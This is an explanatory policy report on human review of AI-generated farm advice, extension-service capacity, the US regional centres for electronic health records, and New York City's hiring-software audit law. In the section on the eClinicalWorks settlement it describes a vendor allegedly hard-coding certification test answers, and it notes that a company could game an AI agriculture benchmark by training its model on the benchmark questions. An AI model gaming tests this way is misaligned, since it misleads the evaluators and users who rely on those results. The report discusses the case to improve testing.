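Two questions a week per farmer may be an overestimate. Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users each asked about 26 questions in roughly the first year, or one a fortnight. At that rate, checking the answers for 1,000 farmers would still take an officer 25 hours a week.

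Three minutes may be too few, though. Li and colleagues timed their software but don't report how long officers took. Hospitals have more experience with AI drafts, which doctors review before replying to patients' messages. One trial in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it, but Ghana's officers left three-quarters of their drafts unchanged. Pezego's drafts may have been better, or the officers may have checked them less closely.

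An officer with five hours a week to spare could check 100 of the 2,000 answers properly, or spend nine seconds on each.

### Checking only the risky answers

Officers could save time by checking only the answers that could do serious harm. Experts from research centres, Digital Green and the Gates Foundation discussed this in April 2025. Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju report in *Asking the right questions* that the group wanted a human adviser available for pest and disease outbreaks, pesticide advice and doses, credit or legal commitments, and complex diagnoses. The list is sensible, but pests and diseases are also what Farmer.Chat's users ask about most. Pezego covers only pests and diseases, so its officers would still have to check every answer.

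A second AI model could narrow the list further. Li and colleagues compared their judge model with the officers on the 135 workshop drafts. It flagged 18 of them, including 16 of the 19 that the officers had changed. They used it only to score the system, but a service could use a model like this to choose which drafts officers see. For 1,000 farmers, the weekly checking time would then be:

| What the officer checks | Two questions a week each | One question a fortnight each |
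|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 hours | 25 hours |
| Only newly drafted answers (40%) | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Only answers the judge model flags (13%) | 13 hours | 3 hours |

At 2,000 questions a week, this saving would mean that about 44 answers an officer would have changed reach farmers unchanged. Many of those changes might only have added a brand name, but some might have corrected a dose.

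Someone has to decide which answers are risky enough to check. A vendor that pays for the checks has a reason to flag few answers. Farmers may not know when to request a check. Wu, for example, was satisfied with his answer until his sesame seedlings died. A lead farmer in Kenya was pleased to save the vet's fee by asking Farmer.Chat how to treat her cow's lumpy skin disease, though complex diagnoses are on the experts' list. A model that flagged only its low-confidence answers would miss mistakes it made with high confidence.

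The extension service is probably the best body to write the list, because its agronomists know which mistakes ruin crops and it doesn't profit from keeping the list short. Even a crude rule like "check every herbicide recommendation" would have sent Wu's question to an officer. Officers could also check a random 5% of the answers that nobody flagged. In the example with 2,000 questions, that would take a little over four hours a week and find about two of the 44 missed answers. Over a few months, the service would learn whether its filter was missing more answers than expected.

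### Do reviewers catch wrong answers?

People who use automated systems tend to rely on them too much and discount evidence against them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. A randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for this bias in 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

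Other doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given error-free suggestions averaged 85% and the group given some suggestions with planted errors averaged 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

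The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may exist because doctors lacked a correct suggestion, not because an error led them away from the right diagnosis. But an officer who checks drafts has to spot errors whether or not they affect her own reasoning, and the trial gives little reason to think that a training course is enough.

Experience helps more. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, much like Wu's year of good answers. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

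The design of the checking task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Pezego also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, since an officer who agrees with a draft only has to mark it verified, while one who disagrees has to rewrite it. A button that rejects a draft and sends it to a specialist would make disagreeing almost as easy as agreeing.

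None of these studies involved extension officers, who may be more careful when their name is on the advice and the farmer can phone them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But an officer with nine seconds per answer can't be very careful, even if she is accountable for the advice.

### Trust that the officer lends to the app

Farmers see the same "Officer Verified" mark however carefully the officer read the draft. Ghana's officers changed about 14 of every 100 drafts. If that many are flawed, a careful officer who catches 70% of the flawed drafts lets about four through, and a hurried one who catches 20% lets about 11 through. If the mark raises farmers' trust equally in both cases, farmers who rely on the hurried officer may be worse off than if they had known that nobody had properly checked the answers.

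Farmers may also come to trust the app itself, because they see a long run of good advice but not the drafts that an officer had to fix. Jones-Garcia and colleagues warn that AI tools can disappear or break down when short-term funding ends. It could be worse if the money for checking ran out and the app kept working, because farmers would go on trusting unchecked answers based on a record that the officers had helped to create.

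Officers' corrections can also show how much trust the app deserves, if the service keeps and publishes them. The Ghanaian edits already show that pesticide choice and dose need the most attention. To measure how many errors officers miss, the service could add drafts with known errors to their queue and remove them before they reach a farmer. If officers caught all of 30 planted errors, they would probably be missing fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. The service should plant some errors in the busiest weeks of the pest season, when officers have the least time to read.

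## Whether US Cooperative Extension has the staff and skills to assess AI

Extension staff need time and expertise to test a chatbot, check its answers and teach farmers to question it. The American extension service should be the most likely to have such staff, because it is more than a century old and is part of research universities.

### Staff and money

Congress created the Cooperative Extension System with the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. Every state has at least one land-grant university, so called because the federal government gave land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and other practical subjects. These universities place educators in county offices, where they answer questions, hold workshops and visit farms. Educators can take harder questions to specialists on campus. Federal, state and county governments share the cost, and states must match the main federal grants.

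The Cooperative Extension System's *2025-2035 Land-grant University Roadmap* (2026) counts more than 7,500 local educators in 3,300 counties and other areas, slightly more than two in each. Including campus specialists and administrators, Extension had about 12,700 full-time-equivalent professionals in 2018, 28% fewer than at its peak in 1979. States planned for about 13,100 in 2024, but they stopped reporting actual numbers after 2018, so nobody knows whether they reached that number. Total spending is about $2.8 billion a year in 2020 dollars, somewhat less than before the 2008 recession. The federal share fell from 42% in 1973 to 18% in 2024.

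About 27% of extension staff time went to agriculture between 2007 and 2018, and the rest went to natural resources, nutrition, youth clubs and community work. If that share still holds, about 3,500 people work on agriculture, or one for roughly every 540 of the country's 1.9 million farms. That is close to the recommended ratio of one to 500, and many poorer countries have far fewer staff per farm. So American farmers have extension staff to ask about AI, though those staff may not know enough to advise them.

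Recent cuts have mostly hit extension staff who would not have assessed a farm chatbot. In 2025 Congress ended funding for SNAP-Ed, which taught low-income families about food. University of Illinois Extension expected to lose 217 staff as a result. Up to a quarter of Michigan State's extension staff faced layoffs, most of them in health and nutrition, according to WKAR's *MSU Extension to lay off up to a quarter of staff* (2025).

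Further federal cuts could reach the Extension staff who would assess AI. The main Smith-Lever grants stayed at $325 million a year from 2024 to 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture's 2027 budget notes. The President's 2027 request would reduce them to $175 million, though Congress doesn't have to agree. It would also end the $265 million a year that supports research at state agricultural experiment stations, which supply much of what Extension teaches. Extension spends a little over $200,000 a year per professional, so losing $150 million in Smith-Lever grants would be equivalent to losing up to 700 posts, about 5% of the total.

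The request also puts more emphasis on competitive research grants (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Universities can use formula funding, which arrives every year, to employ permanent staff. Competitive grants run out after a few years, but AI tools need testing for as long as vendors keep changing them.

### What leaders and field staff said about AI

The Extension Foundation, which runs ExtensionBot, has tried to find out how ready Cooperative Extension is for AI. Its *2026 Extension Foundation National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey, online focus groups and two workshops with leaders of extension and agricultural research between June and September 2025. In all, 175 people from 66 universities took part. The survey went to all 112 land-grant universities and received 47 responses from 29 states.

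Of those who responded, 73% said their leadership was enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic about AI, and 40% said AI was a stated strategic priority. Few of their institutions had reorganised to deal with it.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| No new leadership post for AI | 94% |
| No new staff or faculty post for AI | 91% |
| No change in existing leaders' duties to cover AI | 87% |
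| Unsure whether current policies deal adequately with AI's risks | 53% |
| Unsure about the overall direction of AI policy | 52% |
| Didn't know which policies, if any, had changed because of AI | 30% |
| Units working together on AI | 17% |

Weibe and colleagues conclude that most extension professionals have had no structured training in AI, though they give no figure. Focus group participants said staff mostly teach themselves or learn from colleagues. Leaders made training their top priority and proposed a national certificate programme with beginner and advanced levels.

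In February 2026 the researchers added field staff, whom they met at a conference in Savannah, Georgia. Field staff agreed with leaders that they needed clear policies and proper training, and that AI should support human experts, not replace them. But leaders expected AI to save time, while field staff said they spent the time they saved checking what the AI had written. They saw learning about AI as one more duty on top of a full workload. Leaders were mostly optimistic, while field staff were closer to resigned. Field staff also worried more about the energy and water that data centres use, because Extension teaches people to conserve resources.

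Some of these complaints affect whether agents could assess AI for farmers. Field staff said that the cost of tools and their universities' cybersecurity rules limited what they could try, which would also limit which apps they could test. Some feared that they would stop producing knowledge and end up checking other people's instead. Assessing chatbots is mostly checking, so a university that wants it done should probably hire someone for the job. But field staff also saw themselves as the public's first defence against misinformation, and might mind checking less when it benefits farmers.

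### How far to trust 47 answers

The survey is too small to give precise percentages. Even if the 47 responses were a random sample, the true share of institutions with no new AI staff post could range from about 80% to 97%, and the share of people unsure about the direction of policy from 38% to 66%.

The respondents were self-selected rather than randomly sampled, and 21 states are missing. Leaders made up 67% of respondents in the main report, but 61% in its web version, *2026 National AI Report* (2026). The 61% figure matches the breakdown by role, in which 34% were directors and 27% were executive leaders.

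Who answered the survey matters more for some findings than others. A dean should know whether the university has created a post for AI. Respondents were also probably more interested in AI than people who ignored the survey, so universities without such posts may be even more common than it suggests. The finding about optimism is much weaker, because many respondents were in effect rating themselves and their close colleagues. If half of a mostly senior group don't know where policy is heading, a county educator is unlikely to know either.

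A university without an AI post in Extension may still have experts elsewhere on campus, as Illinois does. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and universities may have hired people since. In March 2026, ECOP, the committee that represents extension directors, asked for help with a first national inventory of Extension's AI specialists, courses, tools and policies (ECOP, 2026). The Extension Foundation has chosen five training projects to fund, including a University of Florida program for AI credentials.

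The evidence from field staff is harder to weigh, because Weibe and colleagues don't report how many took part or how many held each view. The staff's complaints are plausible and specific, but they may come from a vocal few. The foundation also has an interest in the conclusions drawn from them. The report presents ExtensionBot as an answer to staff worries about checking because the tool draws on vetted content, but it includes no evidence that staff who use the tool spend less time checking.

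The study was mainly about how Extension should use AI in its own work. Weibe and colleagues recommend audits and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) for AI-generated content, but they do not propose testing the commercial chatbots that farmers use. They also want Extension to teach communities about AI. If universities followed all the recommendations, educators would be better trained but would still have no test results to show a farmer who asked about ChatGPT.

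### How many farmers use AI

In 2026 MorganMyers, an agricultural marketing and public relations firm, surveyed farmers, ranchers and farm retailers with the market research company Ag Access. Of the farmers and ranchers, 75% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini to support their operations (AgWired, *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm*, 2026).

Reports differ on how many farmers use AI tools regularly. AgWired writes that nearly half of users use them at least weekly, which would be around 36% of all farmers. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* puts at least weekly use at 48% of all respondents. Only 24% said they fully or somewhat trusted AI's recommendations for their business, which means many farmers consult tools they don't much trust.

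In another 2026 survey, by the farm software company Bushel, 14% of more than 1,400 American and Canadian farmers said they were using AI tools on their farm today, a far lower share than MorganMyers found, according to Farming Portal's *2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use*. MorganMyers found more use among younger farmers, but age doesn't seem to explain the gap, since 38% of Bushel's respondents were under 50. The wording of the questions probably explains some of it. A farmer who once asked ChatGPT to draft a letter to the bank could truthfully answer yes to MorganMyers and no to Bushel.

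Even 14% of American farms would be about 270,000 farms, or about 75 for each of Extension's 3,500 agricultural staff. At 75% of farms, each staff member would have about 400. Giving each farm one hour of advice a year would take each staff member two weeks at 14% and ten weeks at 75%.

Testing the tools centrally would take far fewer people. Four agronomists could mark 3,000 answers from each of 27 chatbots in about a year, and their posts would cost less than $1 million. USDA already spends $1.6 million a year on its programme for new extension technology, which helped pay for the National AI Report. The total cost would be higher, because the team would also need people to design tests and repeat them when models change, but the country could afford it even with a smaller extension service. The main obstacle is that nobody in Extension has this job. The University of Illinois consortium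 comes closest to doing it, but it uses other AI models as judges and lets companies submit their own answers.

Such a team would need to test general chatbots as well as agricultural ones. St. James's *Farm AI Adoption Grows While Trust Questions Remain* reports that farmers use general-purpose tools more than those made for agriculture. The team would also need people who understand business and finance, as well as agronomists. Among the larger farms in Bushel's survey that used AI, half used it for business or financial analysis and a quarter for agronomy or predicting yields. An agronomist might not notice that a chatbot had misread a loan agreement, a mistake that could cost a farmer as much as choosing the wrong herbicide.

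### An "AI Extension" for small businesses

Small firms outside farming have the same problem, and most have no extension agent to call. *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (Frazier, 2025), an article for Tech Policy Press, proposes that Congress direct public universities to provide such agents for small businesses, as it once directed them to help farmers. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, points out that small companies can't pay employees to study AI the way large ones do. Public universities employ many leading AI researchers, but these researchers mostly write for each other.

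Under Frazier's proposal, university staff would go into local communities and build trust there, as extension agents do. Frazier would require students, scholars and faculty to spend more time showing people practical uses for their work, and hopes the programme would send young Americans to rural areas. The staff would teach business owners to use AI for tasks such as purchasing and hiring, and warn them about relying on it too much. They would also explain how to compare products critically and recognise companies that exaggerate what their AI can do.

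This would give small firms someone to learn from other than the companies that sell AI. But Frazier doesn't propose that the universities test, rate or certify products, so a shop owner would still have to judge each one herself. He cites Amazon's discovery that an AI hiring tool may not pick the best applicants, because unrepresentative training data can lead it to rank some people higher for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. A lesson on this would teach the owner that hiring software can be biased. To find out whether a particular product is biased, she would need to see how it ranked hundreds of applicants. A shop that hires three people a year will never have that many, so someone would have to collect results from many employers.

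Frazier gives no budget or staff numbers. Extension already trains and counsels some small businesses, but the Cooperative Extension System describes the community programmes that do this as "underfunded and dramatically understaffed". The United States has more than 30 million small businesses, most without employees, so if all 7,500 local educators dropped their other work, each would have over 4,000 to serve.

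Hiring one AI adviser for each of the 3,300 areas Extension covers would cost about $700 million a year at Extension's current spending per professional. That is more than twice the main Smith-Lever grants, which the President wants to cut. Regional centres, like those that once helped small clinics adopt electronic health records, would need fewer people.

When Congress created Extension in 1914, agents already had research results to pass on, because researchers had been running field trials for 27 years at agricultural experiment stations funded under the Hatch Act of 1887. An AI adviser today could explain how language models work, but would have few independent tests of the booking, accounting or hiring software that a small firm might buy. Paying for such tests first would cost less than putting an adviser in every county, and would give the advisers something more useful to teach.

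### Teaching people what to ask

Extension is better equipped for teaching people to question AI than for testing AI systems. A workshop needs a room and an educator, and much of what it covers stays true when a vendor changes its model. If each of the 3,500 agricultural staff held two workshops a year for 20 farmers, they would reach 140,000 farmers. That is about half of the farmers who use AI if Bushel's figure is right, or a tenth if MorganMyers's is.

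Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) write in the CGIAR article *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter for farming* that farmers need to learn different things depending on whether they are using a finished product or helping to build one. A farmer whose advice app runs on an existing language model can't change the model, so she needs to know that it hasn't learned from her farm's data, can give wrong answers confidently, and may make assumptions that don't fit her soil or climate.

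Farmers who help build a custom tool need to know more, because their choices affect what it learns. They may have to decide what counts as a healthy plant, find gaps in the data, define good performance and say when not to trust the tool.

The article lists five questions to ask about any AI adviser: how it generates its answers; what data it relies on and whether they are relevant to the farm; why it is confident; what it assumes about soil, pests or rainfall; and whether its advice fits what the community already knows. A farmer can answer the last question herself. She can learn something about the chatbot's assumptions by asking what it has assumed about her field, and she can correct it. But she can't find out what data a commercial model learned from unless the company tells her. If she asks the chatbot why it is confident, it will give a fluent explanation that may have little to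 do with how it produced the answer.

Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues offer no evidence that people who learn to ask these questions make better decisions. The trial of doctors in Pakistan gave little reason to think even 20 hours of training is enough, and a two-hour workshop for farmers probably won't do better. Most American farmers don't trust AI's recommendations, so another general warning would add little. They would gain more from learning which answers to doubt, such as herbicide rates for minor crops, and how to check them against the label.

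The educator needs to learn this first, and most of Extension's staff have had no structured training. She would also need test results that show where each tool tends to fail. Farmers could help with those tests, using the skills that Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues recommend for people who build a custom tool. Farmers know how they would word a question and which wrong answers would make them lose a crop.

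## Regional centres that helped small US clinics adopt electronic records

Small American clinics once had much the same problem with electronic health records (EHRs) that farms now have with chatbots. Their doctors had to choose from hundreds of products they couldn't test, and a bad choice could mean replacing the whole system. Cost and disruption also deterred them. In 2008 only 13% of physicians outside hospitals had even a basic EHR, according to *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program* by Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, who worked for ONC, the federal office that coordinates health IT.

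Congress responded with the HITECH Act of 2009, which borrowed the extension idea. ONC's *Supporting Statement Regional Extension Center Cooperative Agreement Program* quotes the law as authorising a "Health Information Technology Extension Program" to help clinics choose, install and use certified software. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), which ONC commissioned, also traces the model to agricultural extension.

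### Who advised, who tested and who paid

In 2010 ONC signed 62 agreements with 60 local organisations to run Regional Extension Centers. The organisations included universities, consultancies and groups that already worked to improve medical care. Together they were to help at least 100,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and other clinicians adopt electronic records, mainly in small primary care practices, rural clinics and clinics for poorer patients.

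The centres advised clinics but did not certify software. A vendor had to declare that its product met federal criteria, and an accredited body then tested it for certification. Medicare paid a doctor up to $44,000 over five years, and Medicaid up to $63,750 over six, but only for "meaningful use" of a certified EHR. To qualify in 2012, a doctor had to meet 15 core objectives, such as checking prescriptions for drug interactions, and five more from a list of ten.

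Nearly all the centres helped clinics qualify for these payments, 92% helped them choose a product, and about as many dealt with vendors on their behalf. Advisers typically contacted clinics every two weeks, mostly in person. They needed patience as well as technical knowledge, and one told the American Institutes for Research, "I've had doctors cry on me many times". Rural centres hired people who had worked in local clinics.

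Good advisers were scarce. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, looked at 29 earlier programmes of this kind and found that advisers needed experience of small practices as well as knowledge of software, vendors and how a clinic organises its work. Programme leaders warned that few people had all of this. Several centres dealt with the shortage by building teams that included both IT experts and nurses or practice managers. An extension service could do the same for AI by pairing an agronomist with someone who knows how to test models.

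By June 2013 the centres had enrolled 133,922 primary care clinicians, 44% of the national total and 52% of those in rural areas. Lynch and colleagues report that 86% of all enrolled clinicians were using an electronic health record and 48% had demonstrated meaningful use. The programme cost $720 million, or about $5,400 per clinician enrolled by then, roughly an eighth of the maximum Medicare would pay each doctor for using the software.

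Enrolment didn't always mean much contact, as was also true for Kenya's contact farmers. When American Institutes for Research surveyed physicians who had EHRs, only 46% of those enrolled with a centre said they had received help from one. Some of the others may not have recognised the name, since the Los Angeles centre, for example, was called HITEC-LA. A quarter of physicians who had never enrolled also said a centre had helped them. But some enrolled physicians may have received very little help.

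### Did the centres make a difference?

American Institutes for Research matched physicians who had enrolled in the programme to similar physicians who hadn't. It sent questionnaires to 4,638 of them in 2014, and half replied. The researchers then telephoned physicians who had electronic health records and worked in the kinds of practice the programme was for, and checked federal records to see who had received payments.

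| Outcome, adjusted for differences between practices | Enrolled | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an EHR in 2010 or later | 89% | 58% |
| Received a meaningful use payment | 68% | 12% |
| Found it difficult to choose an EHR | 33% | 29% |
| Found it difficult to redesign their work around it | 54% | 51% |
| Found it difficult to protect privacy and security | 16% | 9% |

The first two gaps are very large, but physicians chose whether to enroll. Those with no interest in EHRs had little reason to enroll, and matching on the type of practice can't fully correct for that. In the evaluation, 35% of the physicians who later enrolled already had their EHR by 2009, before the centres opened, compared with 21% of the others. The two groups therefore differed from the start. In terms of odds, though, the early gap was about twofold and the later one more than sixfold, so the centres probably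 caused some of the increase.

A 2012 federal audit report, which Healthcare Dive summarises, found that Medicare doctors who worked with the centres were only twice as likely to receive payments as those who did not. This gap is harder to interpret, because doctors who planned to claim the money had an obvious reason to enroll.

This evidence does not show that the centres helped doctors choose good software. Enrolled physicians found choosing software no easier than other physicians did. The advice may have made little difference, or it may have helped physicians who would otherwise have struggled more. The American Institutes for Research had no earlier data to tell which. Enrolled physicians were also less likely to agree that EHRs improved patient care. The researchers suggest that the centres brought in sceptics who felt they had to adopt EHRs.

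### Eight visits in New York

New York City has better evidence on whether patients benefited. The city's health department ran the Primary Care Information Project, which gave practices in poor neighbourhoods subsidised software and sent advisers to help them use it. In 2010 the project set up the city's federal extension centre.

Ryan, Bishop and colleagues (2013), in *Small physician practices in new york needed sustained help to realize gains*, tested whether care improved. They used claims from 2007 to 2010 from 13 private insurers to compare physicians in the project with matched physicians elsewhere in New York State, both before the software arrived and up to two years afterwards. HealthExec's *Small practices need help to improve outcomes with EHRs* reports 360 participating clinicians.

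Among physicians in the project, quality of care improved only for those who had used the software for at least nine months and received eight or more technical visits. According to Medical Xpress' *Electronic health records with technical assistance can improve patient care* (2013), the measures that improved were screening for breast cancer, colorectal cancer and chlamydia, and eye examinations and urine tests for patients with diabetes. Physicians with little or no help showed no significant improvement even after two years. Ryan and colleagues call the gains small and limited to a few measures.

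Because nobody assigned the visits at random, a practice that arranged eight may have been better organised than one that arranged two, and might have improved anyway. It could also have asked for more help because it was struggling, in which case the study would understate the visits' effect. One author worked for the project, but the main result, that joining the project made no difference by itself, does not favour it.

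*Bringing High Performing Systems to Small Practices* (Parsons, Shih and colleagues, 2013), the project's own final report, includes a more favourable comparison. Reviewers read patient charts at 71 practices. Those with EHRs improved significantly on seven of nine measures, while those still using paper improved on three. But two of the nine measures were whether the chart recorded a patient's body mass index and smoking status. Software that prompts for this information can raise those scores without any change in treatment. Insurance claims avoid that problem because they show which tests a patient had.

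If clinics need eight visits each, a national programme can afford them. The centres worked with nearly 30,000 practices, so eight visits to each would be about 240,000 visits. An adviser making two visits a day, 200 days a year, would make 400 a year, so the visits would take about 600 years of staff time. At what US Cooperative Extension spends per professional, that would cost about $120 million, a sixth of the programme's cost. Clinics that adopt AI might need visits for longer, because vendors keep changing their models.

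### Paid when the clinic adopts

Each centre received $500,000 to $750,000 a year for its first two years. It earned the rest, up to $5,000 per clinician, when a clinician enrolled, adopted an EHR and demonstrated meaningful use. A centre therefore lost money if its adviser persuaded a doctor to wait for better software.

The payments at least didn't depend on which product the doctor bought. But some of the centres' subcontractors were resellers, companies authorised to sell a particular vendor's EHR. Their position was similar to that of California's pest advisers who work for chemical retailers. American Institutes for Research doesn't report how many resellers took part or whether they steered clinics towards their own product. This omission matters because nearly half the centres passed more than a quarter of their grant to contractors who gave technical help.

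Several centres also tried to negotiate group discounts with preferred vendors. Large vendors were hard to attract, and one centre chose its vendors but never agreed contracts with them. Doctors showed little interest. They often relied on recommendations from other doctors, and some vendors offered better prices on the open market.

An employee of one vendor defended preferred lists by arguing that nobody could learn all 1,300 certified products from 700 vendors, so a centre should work mainly with about five. The employee's company might have benefited from such a list, but the argument is a good one. An adviser who knows five products well will notice faults that she would miss if she had seen each of 1,300 once. The value of the list depends on how the centre picks the five. Vendors wanted centres to favour those with the largest local market share, which would show a doctor what her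 neighbours had bought but not whether it worked. A centre could instead base its choice on published test results and take no money from vendors.

Centres could avoid relying on vendors by charging clinics, but fees discouraged clinics from signing up. Two thirds of the centres gave their help free. Louisiana's centre charged solo doctors $500 if they already had an EHR and $1,250 if they didn't. Four of the 17 centres the evaluators studied closely began with fees but dropped them because charging made it hard to enroll clinicians. Fourteen centres also had a Medicare contract to investigate complaints about doctors, so taking fees from those doctors would have looked like a conflict of interest.

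The federal grants were due to end by January 2016. Twenty-two centres had secured money to continue in some form, a few of them from state Medicaid agencies that wanted help for their own doctors. Others hoped to sell their services to specialists and larger organisations. Most people the evaluators interviewed doubted that clinicians would or could pay, particularly once the incentive payments stopped. Experienced advisers were already leaving for hospitals and vendors. The small practices the programme was meant for were the least likely to keep their adviser, even though the later stages of meaningful use were harder than the first.

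### Sixteen drug codes

All 140 practices in one of the New York project's pilot schemes used software from eClinicalWorks, one of the largest EHR vendors in the country. In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over how it had obtained its certificate.

To be certified, electronic health record software had to be able to retrieve the standard code for any drug from a complete database. The certifying body's test used only 16 codes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* alleges that eClinicalWorks typed those 16 codes directly into its software instead of building the general capability, so the tester saw the same results a working product would have shown.

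The government also alleged that the software didn't accurately log what its users did, failed in some situations to record orders for scans or check for drug interactions, and didn't meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's system. MedCity News (2017) reports allegations that the company paid at least $392,000 in kickbacks to customers who promoted its product. The settlement resolved these claims without any finding of liability. In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, the health IT specialist Stanley Nachimson compares the case to that of Volkswagen, which found a way to beat emissions tests.

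The alleged trick would not have worked if the tester had drawn 16 drugs at random from the full database on the day of the test. A product that contained only a handful of codes would have had practically no chance of passing, and even one that covered 90% of the database would have passed only 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). The test could have stayed just as short, provided the vendor didn't know the questions in advance. A company that enters AI AgriBench could exploit the same weakness by training its model on the questions it receives.

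An adviser at a regional centre could see that eClinicalWorks was certified, but she could not learn from the certificate how it had passed. If she had tried the software herself, she would probably have seen the right drug name on the screen and had no reason to look for the code behind it. She could have caught the faulty log by performing a few actions and checking whether the software recorded them. Scan orders that went missing only in certain situations would have been much harder to find, and she had little reason to look because an accredited body had already tested the product.

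Advisers noticed that certification was a poor guide to quality. They told the American Institutes for Research about certified products that couldn't produce the reports a doctor needed to qualify for payments. Some vendors charged extra for essential functions or were slow to provide support. One adviser complained of "no clear market signal about the value of any one certified EHR". Centres took such problems to the vendors, with mixed results. Separating advice from certification kept the centres from judging products they had recommended, but the advisers, who saw the products in daily use, didn't decide which ones stayed certified.

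Brendan Delaney, who brought the lawsuit in May 2015, had that kind of experience as a former software technician for New York City's Division of Health Care Access and Improvement. The U.S. Department of Justice says his complaint alleged that bugs and other problems made the software ineligible for incentive payments. American law lets a private person sue over false claims on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and Delaney received about $30 million. Few advisers could count on such a reward for reporting a bad product, so a certifier would do better to collect their complaints routinely and retest a product when several advisers report the same fault.

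The settlement added some oversight that the original test lacked. For five years, an independent organisation had to assess the company's quality controls and report every six months. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, offer them free updates, and transfer their data to another vendor without charge if they wanted to leave. The transfer requirement matters to small clinics, which may keep using bad software because they can't get their records out.

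Many customers stayed, or others replaced them. A 2022 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, *PERMENTER et al v. ECLINICAL WORKS LLC*, gives the company's own figure of more than 130,000 clinicians using its software. The order comes from a second whistleblower case, in which three people again accuse eClinicalWorks of obtaining certification by fraud.

### Certifying the clinic instead of the software

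The grants for regional centres ended before clinics began to adopt today's AI tools, such as software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Two private bodies have taken up part of the work. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals and other health care organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI brings together health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI, and they planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

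Under the guidance, organisations that use AI should make someone responsible for it, protect patients' data, check tools for bias and keep monitoring them. Under the HITECH Act, the product was certified and the clinic only had to buy it. A certificate for the clinic can't be obtained by typing codes into software, and it doesn't go out of date each time a vendor changes a model. But a clinic could have excellent procedures and still not know whether its AI tool works.

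A large hospital can test a tool on its own patients, but a small clinic has too few. Suppose a clinic sees ten patients a year with a condition the tool is meant to flag, and the vendor claims it catches 90% of cases. A worse tool that catches only 75% would still flag at least nine of the ten in about one year out of four, so the doctor could easily believe the vendor's claim. If 30 such clinics pooled their results for a year, they would have 300 cases, and the difference between catching 270 and catching 225 would be obvious.

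Regional centres would be well placed to pool the clinics' case counts, because their staff would already be visiting and could make sure that every clinic counted cases in the same way. The advisers that Frazier proposes for small businesses could do the same with hiring software.

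## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

New York City made each employer responsible for an audit of its hiring software, rather than having advisers pool employers' results. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose staff must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, and must publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

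### Which tools, and which auditors

The law covers software that turns data about a person into a score, classification or recommendation, but only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city reads that phrase narrowly, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached another way. A firm that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, even if the score decides most close cases.

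The employer or employment agency using the tool must make sure the tool has a valid audit. Several employers can share an audit, but according to National Law Review, an employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

In its rules for the law, DCWP (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone who can judge the tool objectively and impartially. The rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the company that wants a good result can still choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment changed.

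The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes how often the tool selected people from each group, how many applicants were in each group, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also tell applicants in the city that it uses such a tool and what the tool assesses. If an applicant asks in writing, the employer has 30 days to explain what data the tool collects and where they come from, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Applicants can request a different selection process. DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out, but DCWP's rules don't require the employer to offer an alternative.

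### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which the tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

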